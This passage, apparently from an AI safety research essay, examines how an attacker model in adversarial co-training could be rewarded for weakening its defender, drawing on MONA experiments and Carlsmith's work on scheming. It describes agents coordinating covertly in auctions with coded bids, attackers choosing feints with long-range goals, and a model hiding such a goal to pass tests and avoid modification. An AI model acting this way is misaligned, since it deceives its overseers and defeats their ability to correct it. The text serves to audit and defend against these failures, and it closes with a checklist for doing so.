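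A red-teaming developer who adapted SOAR's reward to attacks would make the same mistake. The attacker would still earn more for teaching defenders badly, even if only a copy of the defender trained on each attack and each reward was limited to a single episode.

Training can also reward shaping through predictions of later effects. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that a supervisor who could perfectly predict an action's consequences might produce the same gradients as the consequences themselves. A judge that rewarded attacks because they seemed likely to weaken the defender in later rounds would reward shaping immediately. AdvGRPO's second judge does a milder version of this within a conversation.

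MONA also depends on good approval. When Heath replaced exact approval with learned classifiers, the agent in the best run never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects too little training. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat even with good approval, because an agent won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't recognise. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

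The MONA experiment closest to adversarial training was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more in half of them. Under MONA, the agents learned from one auction at a time and bid up to their limits, as expected. Ordinary training covered the whole series, and the researchers expected the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes using the size of an opening bid as a code, and briefly earned more. But they always went back to competing, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented stable coordination.

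### The episode that training enforces

These measures can protect against shaping only if developers know where the adversary's reward stops, which is the end of what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. In a run from January 1 to July 1, this period can't be longer than six months, because no gradient can depend on anything after July 1, but it may be far shorter.

The span of time over which training rewards a model for planning ahead can differ from the episode that a developer intuitively has in mind. For example, training can give a language model a reason to prepare for later tokens even if the developer thinks of each token prediction as a separate episode. A transformer reuses some of its internal calculations when it predicts later tokens, and Carlsmith understands that training rewards it for making those calculations useful in advance.

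### Goals that training did not pay for

Even a correctly enforced boundary limits only what training rewards, so a model might still learn a goal that extends past it. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model that trains on maths problems for five minutes at a time might learn the goal of getting the problem solved, whether or not that happens within the five minutes. Models may also measure time in tokens or turns, which wouldn't correspond neatly to the calendar time that defines an episode.

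Hubinger suggests that a model might go on valuing the future past an artificial episode boundary. This is especially relevant to co-training because, after a conversation ends, its effects stay in the defender's weights, and the attacker will meet that defender again.

The main argument against expecting such goals is that training penalises them whenever they reduce reward. If Carlsmith's maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get no reward and training would discourage the behaviour. Single-episode training would discourage the feint in the two-attack example for the same reason. Developers can strengthen this pressure by offering the model a choice between reward now and a larger benefit later, then training it not to choose the later benefit.

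But a long-range goal doesn't always reduce an attacker's single-episode reward. If two attacks are equally successful and one teaches the defender less, an attacker with a long-range goal could always choose that one, and single-episode reward wouldn't discourage the choice. A small reduction in reward might also take a long time to matter. If both attacks succeed about half the time and the preferred one succeeds 1 percentage point less often, a developer would need roughly 5,000 attempts with each for the difference to equal one standard error. Training would still push against the preference on average, but slowly and with a lot of noise.

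Offering the model a choice also becomes less reliable once it understands how its training works. Carlsmith points out that a model with a long-range goal might turn down the larger later benefit because accepting it would lead developers to change the goal. He also considers whether gradient descent could create such a goal because having the goal makes a model try harder during training. That would require a series of tiny changes that each raise reward, and he is unsure whether such a series usually exists. He thinks longer episodes may make long-range goals somewhat more likely because they give a model more practice at thinking about distant consequences, though he describes part of this as a hazy intuition.

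A model might instead care about reward itself. If it wants only the reward for the current episode, it has no reason to weaken a defender for the next one. Carlsmith also considers a model that wants to do well by whatever reward process developers end up using. This model would have a reason to predict that process and perhaps to manipulate it. An adversary's reward process could include a judge that is still learning.

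Carlsmith suggests testing for models that seek reward within the episode by truthfully telling a model that bad behaviour will earn reward and watching what it does. In a red-teaming version, developers could tell the attacker in some episodes that its success after the defender's next update will count, and in others that it won't. If the attacker chose feints only when later success counted, it would be responding to the stated reward. If it chose them in both cases, it might have a longer-range goal or just a habit. A model hiding such a goal could pass the test by avoiding feints when later success didn't count, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

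### A checklist for auditing a training setup

1. List everything that survives the end of an episode, including both models' weights, stored training data, notes, attack libraries and shared files. Plant a distinctive phrase in one episode and search for it in the inputs to later ones.
2. Measure the adversary's influence. Train two copies of the target on different but equally successful batches of attacks, then compare how vulnerable each copy is to every kind of attack.
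3. Find out which rewards affect each action. Add random amounts to the rewards that arrive after a target update, keep everything else the same, and recalculate the updates for earlier actions. Any change means that credit is crossing the boundary. The amounts should vary between episodes, because a constant could cancel out when the algorithm subtracts an average.
4. Check what the software does at time limits, and whether its estimates of future reward continue past a target update.
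5. Read the adversary's complete input at the start of an episode. Look for anything that shows how the target has changed, such as success counts, earlier replies or the number of the training round.
6. Measure how much one target update changes the success rate of each kind of attack. Repeat this over the longest period for which the adversary can receive credit.
7. Find out whether any reward depends on a prediction of what the target will learn, or on the performance of a copy that has already trained on the attack.
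8. Record how the developers chose checkpoints, settings and training recipes. If later success influenced the choice, rank the candidates again using targets that none of them helped to train.
9. Give the trained adversary pairs of attacks that earn the same immediate reward but teach the target different things. Compare its choices with those of an adversary that trained only against frozen targets. A consistent difference would call for further tests, even if every earlier check had found no leak.
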